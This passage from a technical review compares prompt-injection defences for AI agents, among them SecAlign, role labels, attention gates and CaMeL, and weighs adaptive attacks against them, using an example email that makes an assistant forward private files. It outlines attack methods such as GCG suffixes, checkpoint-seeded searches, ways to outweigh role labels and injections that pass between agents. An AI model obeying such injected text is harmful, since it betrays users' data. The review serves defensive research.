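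The attacks differ, but probably not enough to explain a gap that large. A more likely cause is where each study placed the data. The hierarchy ranks tool output lowest, and Chen and colleagues put the data in that role. If Jia and colleagues put the instruction and the data in one user message, both had the same rank, so there was no conflict between roles for the model to resolve. Their result would then show what happens when an application doesn't use the roles available to it, which is common, rather than how well the hierarchy works.

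Nasr and colleagues tested a stronger attacker by running their search against Gemini 2.5 Pro behind Model Armor, Google's commercial detector. The attacker saw the detector's verdicts but no weights, and over 90% of the attacks both got past the detector and changed what the model did. OpenAI's later training for GPT-5-Mini did better, cutting human testers' successes by about two thirds.

We can't rank the companies by these rates, because the tasks, attackers and numbers of attempts all differ. GPT-5-Mini's result is the most informative for premise 4, because it compares the same model before and after training against attackers who can revise their attacks. Even after training, human attackers succeeded on more than one task in ten, a rate that no operator would accept for an agent with access to private files.

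### Dearer attacks or different ones

Training may have made successful injection harder, or it may have closed off some routes and left others about as easy as before.

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) supports the first possibility. It introduces RETA, which trains a model to reason about whether an action serves the user's task, and tests it in AgentDojo against six adaptive attacks that had no access to the weights. On the small model Qwen3-4B, the attacks' average success rate was 2.9% with RETA and 12.5% with Meta SecAlign's training. Successful attacks took a median of 19 rounds against RETA and 11 against Meta SecAlign. These medians exclude failed attacks, so the true difference in effort is probably larger, although a "round" means something different for each attack.

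On Llama 3.1 8B, the same six attacks succeeded 5% of the time against the model trained with Meta SecAlign, compared with the 96% that Nasr and colleagues reached on the same benchmark. But they succeeded only about 14% of the time against the undefended model, so either the attacks were weak or the model was too poor an agent to carry out the attacker's instructions. A low success rate under "adaptive attack" is therefore weak evidence that a defense works unless the same attack often succeeds against the undefended model.

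Even when an attack is hard to find, it may be easy to repeat. Yang and colleagues searched for their universal suffix once, and using it on another user takes only one more email. *PISmith*'s attacker model likewise needs training only once. Making the search harder protects an assistant from a lone supplier who writes by trial and error, but it offers less protection once somebody publishes a suffix that works on a popular model.

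*Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) points to the second possibility. Its attack plants an instruction that lies dormant until something the user says in a later turn triggers it. In 2,002 simulated episodes, the 70-billion-parameter Meta SecAlign stopped every ordinary injection, which had succeeded 18.7% of the time without the defence. It never acted on a dormant instruction in the turn when the text arrived, but in 11.8% of episodes it did so one turn later, when the malicious text was part of the conversation's history and the newest message was a harmless one from the user. SecAlign's training covers only single turns, so it doesn't include this situation, and the attack exploited that gap without any search.

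*Learning to Inject* (2026) draws a similar conclusion from testing a learned attacker, AutoInject, against the same model. The model often completed the user's task while also following the injection. The paper interprets this as a sign that the attacker finds gaps in the learned preference rather than overwhelming it.

The two possibilities have different consequences for premises 3 and 4. If training has only made attacks harder, it has lowered s(x) for nearly every text. Premise 3 then describes the model well, since the model has one graded preference with a larger margin, and premise 4 holds for any attacker with enough resources. A developer could keep making attacks harder until few attackers had the resources to succeed.

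If training has mostly changed which attacks work, it lowered s(x) for texts like those in the training data and much less for others. In that case, the average margin that SecAlign's training produces is a poor guide to safety, and it is misleading to picture a single preference that an attacker must outweigh. The attacker needs the right starting point more than a long search. The checkpoint experiments favour this account, because extra steps hardly helped GCG from its usual starting point, while a suffix from a related model worked immediately. RETA's results and those for GPT-5-Mini show that some attacks now also take more effort.

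Developers can train on gaps of this kind. Chen and colleagues found it impractical to include optimised attacks in SecAlign's training data, but *SecPO* (October 2026) does include them. It generates injections with an attacker, trains Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on them, and reuses them to train the newer and larger Qwen3.6-27B. The study reports that the average success rate of adaptive attacks fell from 92.6% to 9.2%. Qwen's average score on six tests of general ability was 88.9% before training and 89.1% after it, so the model didn't become more robust by becoming less useful.

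That is the best result so far for training alone against adaptive attackers. It counts against the word "always" in conclusion A but doesn't yet refute premise 4. Attack success rates against SecAlign were also in single digits until other researchers searched from better starting points, and nobody outside the *SecPO* study has had time to try the same with its models. The natural next tests are a checkpoint attack on the Llama version, whose original weights are public, and a learned attacker like *PISmith*'s, trained against the finished Qwen model, with success reported at each number of queries.

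## Adaptive attacks on models with built-in role labels

No published test shows that role labels close the gap between fixed and adaptive attacks, which would require attack success to stay near zero however long the attacker searched. Labels have lowered success rates, sometimes by a lot, but in the most demanding test a search still succeeded on half of the examples, using about three times the computing power it needed against the same model without labels.

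Three studies have run optimised attacks on labelled models, all by researchers testing their own defences. Kariyappa and Suh attacked segment embeddings and their own per-layer vectors, and Zhang and colleagues attacked their Provenance-Aware Transformer. In *Heads of Security*, Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026) attacked their newer design, which puts learned gates on every attention head. As of early October 2026, no outside group appears to have published an optimised attack on any of these designs. The attack on segment embeddings comes closest to an outside test because Kariyappa and Suh didn't invent them, but they used segment embeddings as a baseline for their own method to beat.

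The newest design divides tokens into three groups: trusted text (the system prompt, the user's messages and the model's own output), untrusted text (tool outputs), and the template's special tokens. For each pair of groups, every head learns a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the attention weight before the weights are rescaled to sum to one. If a head's gate is 0.1 for untrusted text and 1 for trusted text, a token in an email returned by a tool gets a tenth of the weight of an equally relevant token in the user's request. The Provenance-Aware Transformer uses a single table of penalties for all heads, whereas here some heads can still attend to the email while others give it little weight. Training sets only the gates, which total 18,432 numbers for gpt-oss-20b, and leaves the rest of the model unchanged.

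The table below gives attack success rates in percent. "No labels" means the standard design with comparable training against injections. Penman recommends judging each defence by its change from its own baseline, which is the only safe comparison here because the tasks, attacks and budgets differ between studies.

| Study | Model and training | Attack and budget | Undefended | No labels | With labels |
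|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kariyappa and Suh | Llama 3.2 3B, fine-tuning | White-box GCG, 50 steps | 77.5 | 38.0 | Segment embeddings 48.1, per-layer vectors 4.1 |
| | Llama 3.2 3B, preference optimisation | White-box GCG, 200 steps | 77.5 | 29.1 | Segment embeddings 46.6, per-layer vectors 5.2 |
| | Qwen2.5 7B, fine-tuning | White-box GCG, 50 steps | 99.5 | 88.0 | Segment embeddings 36.6, per-layer vectors 22.6 |
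| | Qwen2.5 7B, preference optimisation | White-box GCG, 200 steps | 99.5 | 32.0 | Segment embeddings 7.7, per-layer vectors 1.6 |
| | Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuning | White-box GCG, 50 steps | 99.5 | 77.0 | Segment embeddings 19.9, per-layer vectors 11.3 |
| | Llama 3.1 8B, preference optimisation | White-box GCG, 200 steps | 99.5 | 13.0 | Segment embeddings 4.0, per-layer vectors 2.8 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Llama 3 8B Instruct, fine-tuning | White-box GCG, one suffix for many inputs, 2,000 steps | 50.7 | 3.2 | Rings 1.4 |
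| | Llama 3 8B Instruct, fine-tuning | White-box NeuExe, one text for many inputs, 2,000 steps | 48.4 | 19.7 | Rings 1.6 |
| Shilov and colleagues | gpt-oss-20b, preference optimisation | Black-box, trained attacker, 100 goals | 97 | 85 | Gates 10 |
| | Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, preference optimisation | Black-box, trained attacker, 100 goals | 99 | 82 | Gates 1 |
| | gpt-oss-20b on AgentDojo | White-box search, 120-token suffix | 50 after 2.2–2.3 × 10¹⁶ operations | 50 after 2.2–2.3 × 10¹⁶ | Gates: 50 after 6 × 10¹⁶ |
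| | gpt-oss-20b on InjecAgent | White-box search, 120-token suffix | 50 after 0.85–0.95 × 10¹⁶ operations | 50 after 0.85–0.95 × 10¹⁶ | Gates: 50 after 3 × 10¹⁶ |

### Delimiters, segment embeddings and per-layer vectors

Kariyappa and Suh ran GCG on 208 inputs for each model. For every input, the search optimised 100 tokens in front of a command to print a fixed word. They strengthened the search with momentum, which carries part of each step's gradient over to the next.

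Each design was combined with both training methods, so the effects of design and training can be separated. Averaged over the three models, GCG's success rate against reserved delimiters was 68% after ordinary fine-tuning and 25% after preference optimisation. Changing only the training method therefore removed more than half of the successes, even though GCG ran for four times as many steps against the preference-optimised models. Among the fine-tuned models, segment embeddings lowered the average from 68% to 35%, and per-layer vectors lowered it to 13%. Among the preference-optimised models, segment embeddings lowered it from 25% to 19%, and per-layer vectors lowered it to 3%.

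The architecture therefore has an effect of its own, and per-layer vectors had the lowest attack success rate in all six comparisons. Segment embeddings are less dependable, and on Llama 3.2 3B they did worse than delimiters under both training methods. Better training can make up for a simpler design. On Llama 3.1 8B, delimiters with preference optimisation held GCG's success rate to 13% over 200 steps, while per-layer vectors with fine-tuning held it to 11% over 50 steps.

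The comparison between training methods is partly confounded, because fine-tuning updated all of a model's weights and preference optimisation updated only a small set of added ones. The comparison between designs avoids this problem, because each row of the table holds the training fixed. Kariyappa and Suh claim a reduction of between 1.6 and 9.2 times over the next best design, but their figures for Llama 3.1 8B with preference optimisation, 4.0% and 2.8%, give a reduction of only 1.4 times.

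They also use an unusual measure of success, the model's probability of printing the target word. The rates seem to be averages of that probability, since 29.1% of 208 inputs isn't a whole number. An average of 2.8% could mean that the attack always works on six inputs, or that it works about one time in 36 on every input. With greedy decoding, the attack would succeed on six inputs in the first case and none in the second.

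The search broke the two larger undefended models almost every time, but that doesn't show it was strong enough to test the defended ones. Fifty steps is a tenth of a standard GCG run, and 200 is less than half. SecAlign's attack success rates were similarly low until other researchers started the search from an earlier checkpoint's suffix. Nobody has tried a better starting point against per-layer role vectors. The search also used the standard objective, which rewards any text that makes the target word more likely. The gradients pass through the role vectors, so the search accounts for them indirectly, but the objective has no term aimed at weakening their effect. Kariyappa and Suh acknowledge that more advanced attacks might succeed.

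### Gradient attacks on the Provenance-Aware Transformer

Zhang and colleagues tested the ringed Llama 3 8B model against GCG and NeuExe, a gradient attack that optimises text on both sides of the injected command. The attacker had the model's weights and 2,000 steps, and the inputs came from the PI-Attack and DataSentinel sets. Rings lowered the success rate of both attacks to under 2%, although the paper gives NeuExe's rate as 0.87% in the text and 1.56% in the table.

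Fine-tuning provided most of the protection against GCG. Without rings, it cut the attack's success rate from 50.7% to 3.2%, and adding rings lowered it by less than two more percentage points. Rings made a much larger difference against NeuExe, where fine-tuning alone left a success rate of 19.7%.

*CounterSteer* (2026), which describes a defence that shifts a model's hidden states, shows why researchers should also run an attack on the undefended model. Its optimised attack, GCG, succeeded once in 52 attempts on the defended model. But on the undefended model, GCG did no better than plain injections, which worked about half the time, and the paper does not count that run as evidence of a strong attack.

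Zhang and colleagues' search passes this check, since GCG succeeded more than twice as often as fixed attacks on the same two sets. But its 51% success rate is still low. Jia and colleagues ran GCG separately on each input against the same undefended model, and it succeeded every time. Zhang and colleagues instead optimised each text to work across many inputs, which suits a supplier who doesn't know the user's request but makes the search much harder. A separate search for each input would be a better test of whether a winning text exists.

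They attribute the result to the attacker having no gradient that can change a token's ring. But the attacker only needs tokens with attention scores high enough to cancel the finite penalty, and neither GCG nor NeuExe optimizes for such tokens.

An attacker would gain a lot by cancelling the penalty, since the ringed model has little else to protect it. The labelling problem also applies here. If only the injected text was in Ring 3, the rings were tested with labels that a real application couldn't provide.

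### Gates on individual attention heads

Shilov and colleagues' tests avoid the labelling problem because they label the whole tool output as untrusted, including the facts the model needs. Their comparison also keeps training fairly constant. The gated model and the SecAlign version use the same kind of preference pairs and the same loss, but training changes different parameters in each.

For black-box attacks, they used RL-Hammer, a reinforcement-learning attacker, and tested it on InjecAgent, a benchmark of agents with tools. The benchmark's fixed injections succeeded 0% of the time against gpt-oss-20b, even with no defence. A trained attacker succeeded 97% of the time against the undefended model, 85% against the SecAlign version and at most 10% against the gated one.

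The 10% success rate came from an attacker trained against the SecAlign version. The attacker trained against the gated model succeeded only 3% of the time. Shilov and colleagues suggest that it had too little reward to improve through reinforcement learning, because it succeeded in just 3.2% of its training attempts, compared with 80.2% for the attacker trained against SecAlign. The black-box figures therefore show that the gates resist attacks developed against a different model and that this training method works poorly against them. They don't show how well an attacker would do if it had some early successes to learn from, for example by training against a model with half-closed gates.

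The white-box test is the strongest published test of a labelled model. Shilov and colleagues started with the best algorithm from *Claudini* and had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, revise it over 50 rounds, testing each revision on the gated gpt-oss-20b. They developed the algorithm on six examples and chose a version that succeeded on three of them. Then they ran it on 200 new examples from two benchmarks and recorded how much computing power it took to succeed.

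On AgentDojo, the search reached a 50% success rate after about 6 × 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations per example against the gated model, and after 2.2–2.3 × 10¹⁶ against the undefended and SecAlign versions. On InjecAgent, the gates increased the computation needed by a factor of 3.2 to 3.6, while SecAlign's training hardly increased it. A high-end GPU can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak, so 6 × 10¹⁶ operations would take about a minute at that rate. Real searches run less efficiently, but this is still far less computation than the day on a cluster that Nasr and colleagues would allow an attacker.

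Two choices in the experiment probably make the gates' advantage look smaller than it is. The AgentDojo examples were limited to those where a fixed attack had failed against all three models, which leaves out the cases where the undefended model was easiest to break. The algorithm was also tuned against the gated model, and one tuned against SecAlign might break SecAlign sooner. On the other hand, 50 rounds of revision on six examples is a modest effort, and a better algorithm could make the gated model easier to attack. The attack's objective was still the likelihood of a target output, with no separate term for the gates, although choosing revisions by their success on a gated model favours those that get around the gates. Shilov and colleagues conclude that the gated model is harder to attack but that a capable attacker may still succeed.

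The gated models remain useful for most tasks. On AgentDojo without attacks, the gated Llama 3.3 70B completed 58.5% of its tasks, compared with 53.7% for the original. On AgentDyn, a different set of agent tasks, the gated model completed 18.3%, compared with 33.7% for the original, so part of what makes it resist attacks may also make it worse at ordinary work.

### ASIDE and separate streams

Zverev and colleagues tested ASIDE only with fixed attacks, in both the main experiments and the appendices. Their results therefore do not show whether ASIDE's advantage over the standard design on BIPIA and SEP would hold against an attacker who optimises against the rotation.

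Shilov and colleagues claim that their gates withstand adaptive attacks better than ASIDE does, but their main results for adaptive attacks cover only the undefended, SecAlign and gated versions. A comparison on agent tasks would be hard to interpret. They tried several ways of adding ASIDE to gpt-oss-20b, and every version lost most of its ability to call tools, completing about 10% of the tasks in AgentDojo and almost none in three other benchmarks. Poor implementation is an unlikely explanation, since the team includes three of ASIDE's authors. An attacker who wants files forwarded needs the model to call tools, so a low attack success rate on these tasks wouldn't show that ASIDE's rotation protects the model. A fair test would run the same search for each input on the rotated and standard models from the original ASIDE comparison, which work about equally well.

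Su and colleagues didn't report an optimised attack on their multi-stream models either. On the Gandalf password game, fixed prompts already succeed nearly every time, so an optimised attack could raise the success rate only slightly.

### How an attacker can outweigh a label that nobody can forge

In all of these designs, the application sets the label, and nothing in the supplier's email can change it. But the model's decision also depends on the words in the email, which the supplier chooses.

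Suppose the office assistant's decision comes down to two numbers in its hidden state. The number c measures how strongly a passage resembles a command to the assistant, and r is 1 if the passage came from data and 0 if it came from the user. The assistant acts on the passage when

2c − 3r > 0

A clear request from the user has c = 1 and r = 0, which gives 2, so the assistant obeys. The same sentence in the supplier's email has c = 1 and r = 1, which gives −1, so the assistant ignores it. If a search finds extra tokens that raise c to 2, the result is 4 − 3 = 1, and the assistant forwards the files. Because r is still 1, a probe could identify the passage as data with perfect accuracy while the attack succeeds. Linear separability in every layer, which ASIDE comes close to, therefore does not prove safety.

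The supplier can spread the effect across many tokens, none of which has to look like an instruction. Attention adds up contributions from many positions, and later layers transform the total. If each of 35 extra tokens adds only 0.03 to c, together they add 1.05, which is enough in this example. Training fixes the label's contribution before the attacker starts searching, and the attacker can choose from perhaps 100,000 tokens at each position.

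Rotation doesn't prevent this. ASIDE makes the rotated embedding of "Forward" orthogonal to the word's ordinary embedding, but not to the embeddings of other words. With the four-number embedding used earlier, rotated "Forward" is (−1, 3, −2, 0). A different word with the ordinary embedding (−1, 2, −2, 1) would have a cosine similarity of 0.93 with it. Such a close match between two words is unlikely in a real model, whose embeddings have thousands of numbers. But the attacker needs a match only in later hidden states, which combine information from many tokens, and only along the directions that affect the decision. Even without a search by the attacker, some injected tokens in ASIDE activate the direction that Zverev and colleagues associate with instructions.

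A model could use the label in a way that is harder to outweigh. Suppose it acted on a passage when

c(1 − r) > ½

For anything in the email, r = 1, so the left side is zero whatever the supplier writes. A network can learn to multiply like this, but usually only approximately. If it reduced c to a tenth of its value instead of to zero, the supplier would need c to exceed 5, which might be impossible or might just take a longer search. Attention gates are close to this second rule, since they multiply the weight of untrusted tokens, and a learned gate never reaches zero. A gate of 0.1 lowers a token's attention score by about 2.3, and the attacker can try to offset this with a better match to the query.

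In the gated gpt-oss-20b, most heads moved attention away from untrusted text, but a minority moved it towards that text, which seems to help the model flag injected instructions. When Shilov and colleagues kept only these heads' gates and disabled the rest, the model flagged injected instructions in emails 28% of the time, up from 11% without any gates. These heads can also give an email's tokens more influence on the model's decision than they had in the original model, though nobody has tested whether successful attacks rely on this.

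An attacker can also exploit the model's own output, which the gated design treats as trusted and the Provenance-Aware Transformer doesn't penalise. If the attacker gets the model to write the first few words of a harmful tool call, those words become trusted text that supports the rest of the call. The label on the email therefore has to have most of its effect before the model writes them.

This account fits the results, but no study has examined the hidden states during a successful optimised attack on a labelled model. Role probes could be used to do this. Shilov and colleagues used the probes of Ye and colleagues to show that gates make injected text look less like user text, at least for fixed attacks. If a probe still classified a successful optimised injection as tool output, the attack would have outweighed the label. If the probe classified it as user text, the attack would have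 erased the label's effect on the representation. In that case, a design that restored the label at every layer might do better.

### Attacks that take the new component into account

The published searches mostly treat the labelled model as an ordinary model with different weights. An attack on gates or rings could instead start with attention, as ASTRA did against SecAlign, and look for tokens that raise the injected text's attention scores in the heads that most affect the decision.

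The checkpoint attack could also be adapted to these models. The gated model differs from the original only in its gates, so a researcher with the weights could open all of them, find a suffix that works, and then close them step by step, repairing the suffix along the way. With the Provenance-Aware Transformer, the researcher could start with the penalty at zero, where even fixed attacks usually succeed, and raise it gradually. These tests would show whether attack success rates are low because no successful attack text exists or because the search started in the wrong place. Shilov and colleagues have published their code and models, so an outside group could run the first test now.

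## Whether the shared channel is the root cause

A determined search can find inputs that defeat a model even when nobody can forge its role labels, so the shared representation can't be the whole cause of brittle precedence. Those who blame the shared channel can still argue that shared computation is a cause. Other explanations don't involve channels. The oldest comes from image recognition, where the input contains no instructions.

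### Fragile networks without an instruction channel

An image classifier is a network that takes the pixels of a picture and computes a score for each possible label, such as "cat" or "lorry". An adversarial example is a picture that an attacker has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the classifier returns the wrong label.

A linear classifier shows how such small changes add up. Suppose its score for "cat" over "lorry" is

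w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

where each x is a colour value between 0 and 1 and each w is a learned weight. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 of these values. Suppose the weights have an average size of 0.01, and the attacker moves every value by 2/255, which is two steps on the usual brightness scale, in whichever direction lowers the score. The score falls by 150,000 × 0.01 × 2/255, or about 12. That easily overturns a margin of 6, although no single value has changed by even 1%. Real classifiers aren't linear, but their gradients still show an attacker which way to move each value.

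Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) recount in *AutoDojo* that many image defences were reported to be highly robust against fixed attacks, but failed in 2018 when Athalye and colleagues adapted the attacks to them. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defences whose designers had tested them against adaptive attacks.

Each of these classifiers had a single fixed task, and every pixel was data, so none had to rank one source above another. On this view, a search finds text that defeats a language model for the same reason that it finds pixels that defeat a classifier. The shared channel then determines only what the attacker gains, which is a wrong label from a classifier or the user's files from a language model.

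Two prompt searches on language models provide closer evidence for the same point, because neither depended on the model mistaking one source for another. Zou and colleagues used GCG to find jailbreak suffixes. The person who typed the suffix was also entitled to make requests, and the refusals that the suffixes overcame came from the model's training rather than from a higher-ranked message. Bhargava and colleagues forced improbable words out of models that had no training in precedence.

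A defender of the shared-channel argument can reply that a classifier's label should depend on every pixel, whereas the decision to forward files shouldn't depend on the supplier's email. If nothing in the email could affect that decision, the supplier couldn't exploit the network's fragility. In a database, by contrast, an escaped username travels in the same string as the query, but the injection fails because the database interprets the string by exact rules. A successful injection therefore needs both a route from the attacker's text to the decision and a fragile computation along that route.

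Fragility of this kind also does not explain many successful injections. GCG's suffixes look like noise, as altered pixels do, but other attacks are fluent, such as the imitated system instructions that defeated StruQ and the forged reasoning that Ye and colleagues tested. These attacks exploit what a model has learned about who writes in which style. They fit premise 2, that the model has to infer authority from learned cues, better than they fit an explanation based on many small changes adding up.

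### Instructions that belong in the data

Users often want an assistant to act on what it reads. Someone who writes "follow the steps in this file" has given the file's contents some authority. Labeling the file as data would be accurate, but the model would still have to determine whether to follow the steps. Pant and colleagues accept the related point that banning any influence from untrusted text would rule out ordinary question answering.

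*AutoDojo* measures how much this matters by sorting user requests into three groups. A fully specified request gives the action and its details, such as paying a stated sum to a stated account. A "param-open" request gives the action but leaves the details to the content, as in "pay the bill in this email". An "action-open" request leaves the action itself to the content. Ma, Li and colleagues attacked agents across ten defences and five underlying models. A language model rewrote each injection over a few rounds, using only the success rates of earlier versions.

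Attacks succeeded far more often on action-open requests than on the other two kinds. The study also found, again, that fixed attacks make a defence look more effective than it is. PIGuard, a detector, stopped every fixed injection against an agent running GPT-4o mini, but rewritten injections succeeded 28.0% of the time. Five defences had kept the success rate of fixed attacks on that agent close to zero. Only one of them, Progent, which restricts the agent's tool calls, remained effective against the rewritten versions.

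These results suggest a deeper objection to the shared-channel argument. Models must sometimes follow instructions found in data, so developers can't train them to follow a hard rule against doing so. The models have to judge each case partly from its wording, which attackers control. The task would then require a soft preference, however many channels the design has.

But models trained on a hard rule have turned out to be brittle too. StruQ and SecAlign train models to ignore every instruction in the data, without exception. Optimised attacks broke both, even in tests where the user hadn't asked the model to follow any instructions in the data, so the ambiguity of real requests can't explain those failures. That ambiguity does limit what any fix could achieve, because a barrier based only on where text comes from would block a README file that a programmer wants the assistant to follow.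 To let the README through, the barrier would need another way to determine which of its instructions the programmer meant to accept.

### Role labels that arrive late

A third explanation is the order of training. During pretraining, a model processes an enormous amount of text without role labels, and the best clue to who is speaking is usually how the text is written. Fine-tuning then has to teach the model to rely on role labels, which it has barely encountered.

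The probe results of Ye and colleagues, in which style outweighed role tags, fit this account.

*The Illusion of Role Separation* (2025) shows that what a model learns about roles late in training, through fine-tuning, can be shallow. Inserting harmless general sentences, such as "You are an AI assistant", before the key instruction in a system prompt made the fine-tuned models much worse at separating the roles. The key instruction was still in the system role, so a model that had learned what the role means should have treated it the same way. The models had partly learned to treat whatever came near the start of the text as the instruction.

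If late training is the cause, a model that had role labels from the first step of pretraining should be much harder to attack, even with a single token stream. The attack tests on labelled models can't settle this, because the researchers, including Zverev and colleagues with ASIDE and Zhang and colleagues with their rings, all started from ordinary pretrained models. They added the labels late, to networks that already had other ways to work out who is speaking.

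To test the explanation properly, a developer would need pretraining text that identifies the source of every token. Emails, forum threads and chat logs record who wrote each message, but that isn't the same as recording who had authority over whom.

Image classifiers give some reason to doubt that early role labels would be enough. They train on the right task throughout, yet small changes to a picture can still make them misclassify it. Similarly, early labels might stop a model from trusting text because it sounds official, but still leave it vulnerable to a suffix of meaningless tokens. Results from fine-tuned models can't show how much of the brittleness would remain with early labels.

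### A planner that never receives the email

Developers can also leave the model unchanged and build the surrounding system to keep untrusted text away from any model that can call tools. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed using two language models and an ordinary program called the controller. The privileged model can call tools and receives only text from trusted sources, chiefly the user. The quarantined model processes untrusted text and has no tools.

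When the user asks the office assistant for a summary, the controller passes the request to the privileged model. The privileged model requests the latest email and names the result $VAR1. The controller fetches the email and stores it under that name without passing its contents to the privileged model. The privileged model then requests a summary of $VAR1, so the controller sends the email to the quarantined model and stores the summary as $VAR2. The privileged model then instructs the controller to display $VAR2. The quarantined model is the only model that receives the supplier's sentence about forwarding files, and it can't forward anything.

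Text from the quarantined model could contain a new injection, so it must never reach the privileged model. Willison allows one exception, for answers the controller can check, such as a choice from a fixed set of categories.

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, the 2025 paper in which Google DeepMind researchers introduced CaMeL, identifies a gap in this design. Willison (2025) explains the paper's example in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. A user asks the assistant to send Bob a document he requested, and Bob's address and the document's name are in meeting notes. The privileged model has no access to the address, so the quarantined model has to extract it from the notes. An injection in the notes can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead. The assistant still makes the call that the privileged model planned,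 but the document goes to the attacker.

CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning", closes this gap by tracking where each value came from. The privileged model, or planner, first writes the whole task as a program in a restricted version of Python. For the office assistant, the program might be:

```
email = get_latest_email()
summary = quarantined_model("Summarise this email", email)
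show_user(summary)
```

An ordinary software interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls. It attaches tags called capabilities to every value, recording its sources and who may read it, and passes them on to anything computed from that value. Before each tool call, a policy written in advance checks the tags on the arguments and allows or denies the call. Bob's address would be tagged as coming from the meeting notes, so the policy could block the message or ask the user to approve it.

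The guarantee about actions follows from what the planner receives. Let u be the user's request, T the descriptions of the available tools, and x the supplier's email. The planner P writes the program

π = P(u, T)

and the interpreter then runs π with x as data. Since x isn't an input to P, no wording of the email can add a line to π. The three-line program above can't forward files, whatever the supplier writes. Earlier defences tried to keep the log odds s(x) low for every possible email, but here the choice of actions doesn't depend on x, so a search such as GCG has nothing to improve.

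*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this property control-flow integrity, which means that the system makes only the tool calls in a plan that depends on trusted information alone. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) says that an injection can only alter the value of a variable.

The guarantee holds only if the user's request contains none of the attacker's text. If a user pastes a stranger's article into the request, as in OpenAI's example, any injection in it goes directly to the planner. The guarantee also depends on the interpreter working correctly, and *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) warns that Python features such as dynamic typing and exceptions make it hard to give strong guarantees about where information flows.

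People also have to write and maintain the policies, and Willison worries that users who are constantly asked for approval will start to accept everything. Each policy also checks one tool call at a time, as it happens. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore add a step that checks the whole program before it runs, for instance to confirm that a security assistant never disconnects a computer from the network without human approval. Their check treats every loop as if it could stop or continue at any point, so it may reject some safe programs.

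### What the separation costs

The main test of CaMeL was AgentDojo, the same set of simulated agent tasks on which Nasr and colleagues broke Meta SecAlign. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all of the benchmark's injections and completed a comparable number of tasks.

A later test found CaMeL just as secure but much less able to complete tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing system, ran an adapted version of CaMeL's published code on AgentDojo. None of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 tasks without an attack, compared with 59 for SecureClaw. Researchers have little incentive to tune a competitor's system, and some tasks may have failed because of the adaptation, so 30% probably understates CaMeL's completion rate. CaMeL also uses more computing power. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that,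 with GPT-4o as the model, it used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent for the median AgentDojo task.

Peters-Gill and colleagues give a fairer estimate of how much CaMeL reduces task completion, because they had no competing system to promote and ran the same five models with and without it. They used 112 tasks from AssetOpsBench, in which one agent delegates professional work to four specialised ones. CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across all five models, and by an average of 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. One difficulty is that the planner has to write code to process a tool's output before the tool has run, so the researchers had to add a description of the output format to every tool before CaMeL could complete a reasonable number of tasks.

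Screens are harder to plan for. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted the design to agents that operate a computer by looking at screenshots and clicking. The planner can't see the screen, so it writes a branch for every situation it can foresee. The average plan had 41.1 tool calls and 39.7 branches, compared with 4.9 and 3.7 for AgentDojo. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 locating the buttons, the system completed 28% of 109 tasks with one plan and 57% when it could try up to five.

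They also report that a small open model, UI-TARS, completed 29.0% of tasks with isolation and 24.4% without it. The 29.0% figure counts a task as complete if any of three attempts succeeded, and it includes 30 tasks that the benchmark can't score and counts as successes by default. On the tasks the benchmark can score, 15.0% of first attempts succeeded.

Better planners can't recover every lost task. A planner can't list the necessary steps when they are written in untrusted text, which Foerster and colleagues call a fundamental limitation. The request "Follow the steps in this file" is an example. CaMeL can summarise the file or extract a number from it, but it can't carry out the steps unless a developer shows the file to the planner and gives up the guarantee.

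### When untrusted text reaches a planner again

Multi-agent systems come close to an experiment on the cause of injections. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL and running GPT-5.2. A coordinator received the user's request to send Julie a summary of all job applicants. It asked a database agent for the records, then asked a notification agent to send the summary. The researchers had hidden in the database an instruction to email the applicants' details to an outside address.

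The first two planners never received the injected sentence, so the programs they wrote didn't change. But the coordinator's program inserted the summary into its message to the notification agent. That agent's planner treated the entire message as a request from its user and added a line that emailed the data to the attacker.

Their remedy splits each message between agents into an instruction and a set of named values. The interpreter prevents the instruction from depending on any tool's output, and the receiving planner can refer to the values but can't read them. The summary is passed among these values, so the notification agent's planner can have it sent to Julie without access to its text.

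Peters-Gill and colleagues then tested five models on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, with 949 combinations of task and injection per model. The average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent had its own CaMeL, and zero with the divided messages. For GPT-4.1, the most vulnerable model, the rates were 36.1%, 0.5% and zero. In every attack that got past the individual CaMeLs, untrusted text had entered another planner's instructions.

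The benchmark isn't demanding, since its attacks were fixed and GPT-5.5 resisted all of them without any defence. An adaptive attacker would probably raise the 0.2% success rate, because the injected text still reaches a planner there and its wording matters. The attacker couldn't raise the 0% rate by hijacking a planner, as long as the interpreter works correctly, because no planner receives the injected text.

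They also offer a proof that agents with individual CaMeLs always violate control-flow integrity if there are at least two agents and one untrusted tool, and users can ask for any sequence of calls. Like the earlier impossibility proofs, it establishes less than its conclusion suggests. It shows that some request will bring untrusted text to a planner, but the planner must also obey that text for a hijacking to occur.

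### What an injection can do to a summary

CaMeL stops the office assistant from forwarding files in response to the supplier's sentence. The quarantined model still receives that sentence in the same token stream as the request for a summary, and it is as easy to hijack as any other model. A different injection could make it report a new bank account for payments, leave out a price rise, or tell the user to call a fraudster's number. The interpreter would correctly tag the summary as coming from the email and display it as planned, but the tag doesn't show whether the summary is true.

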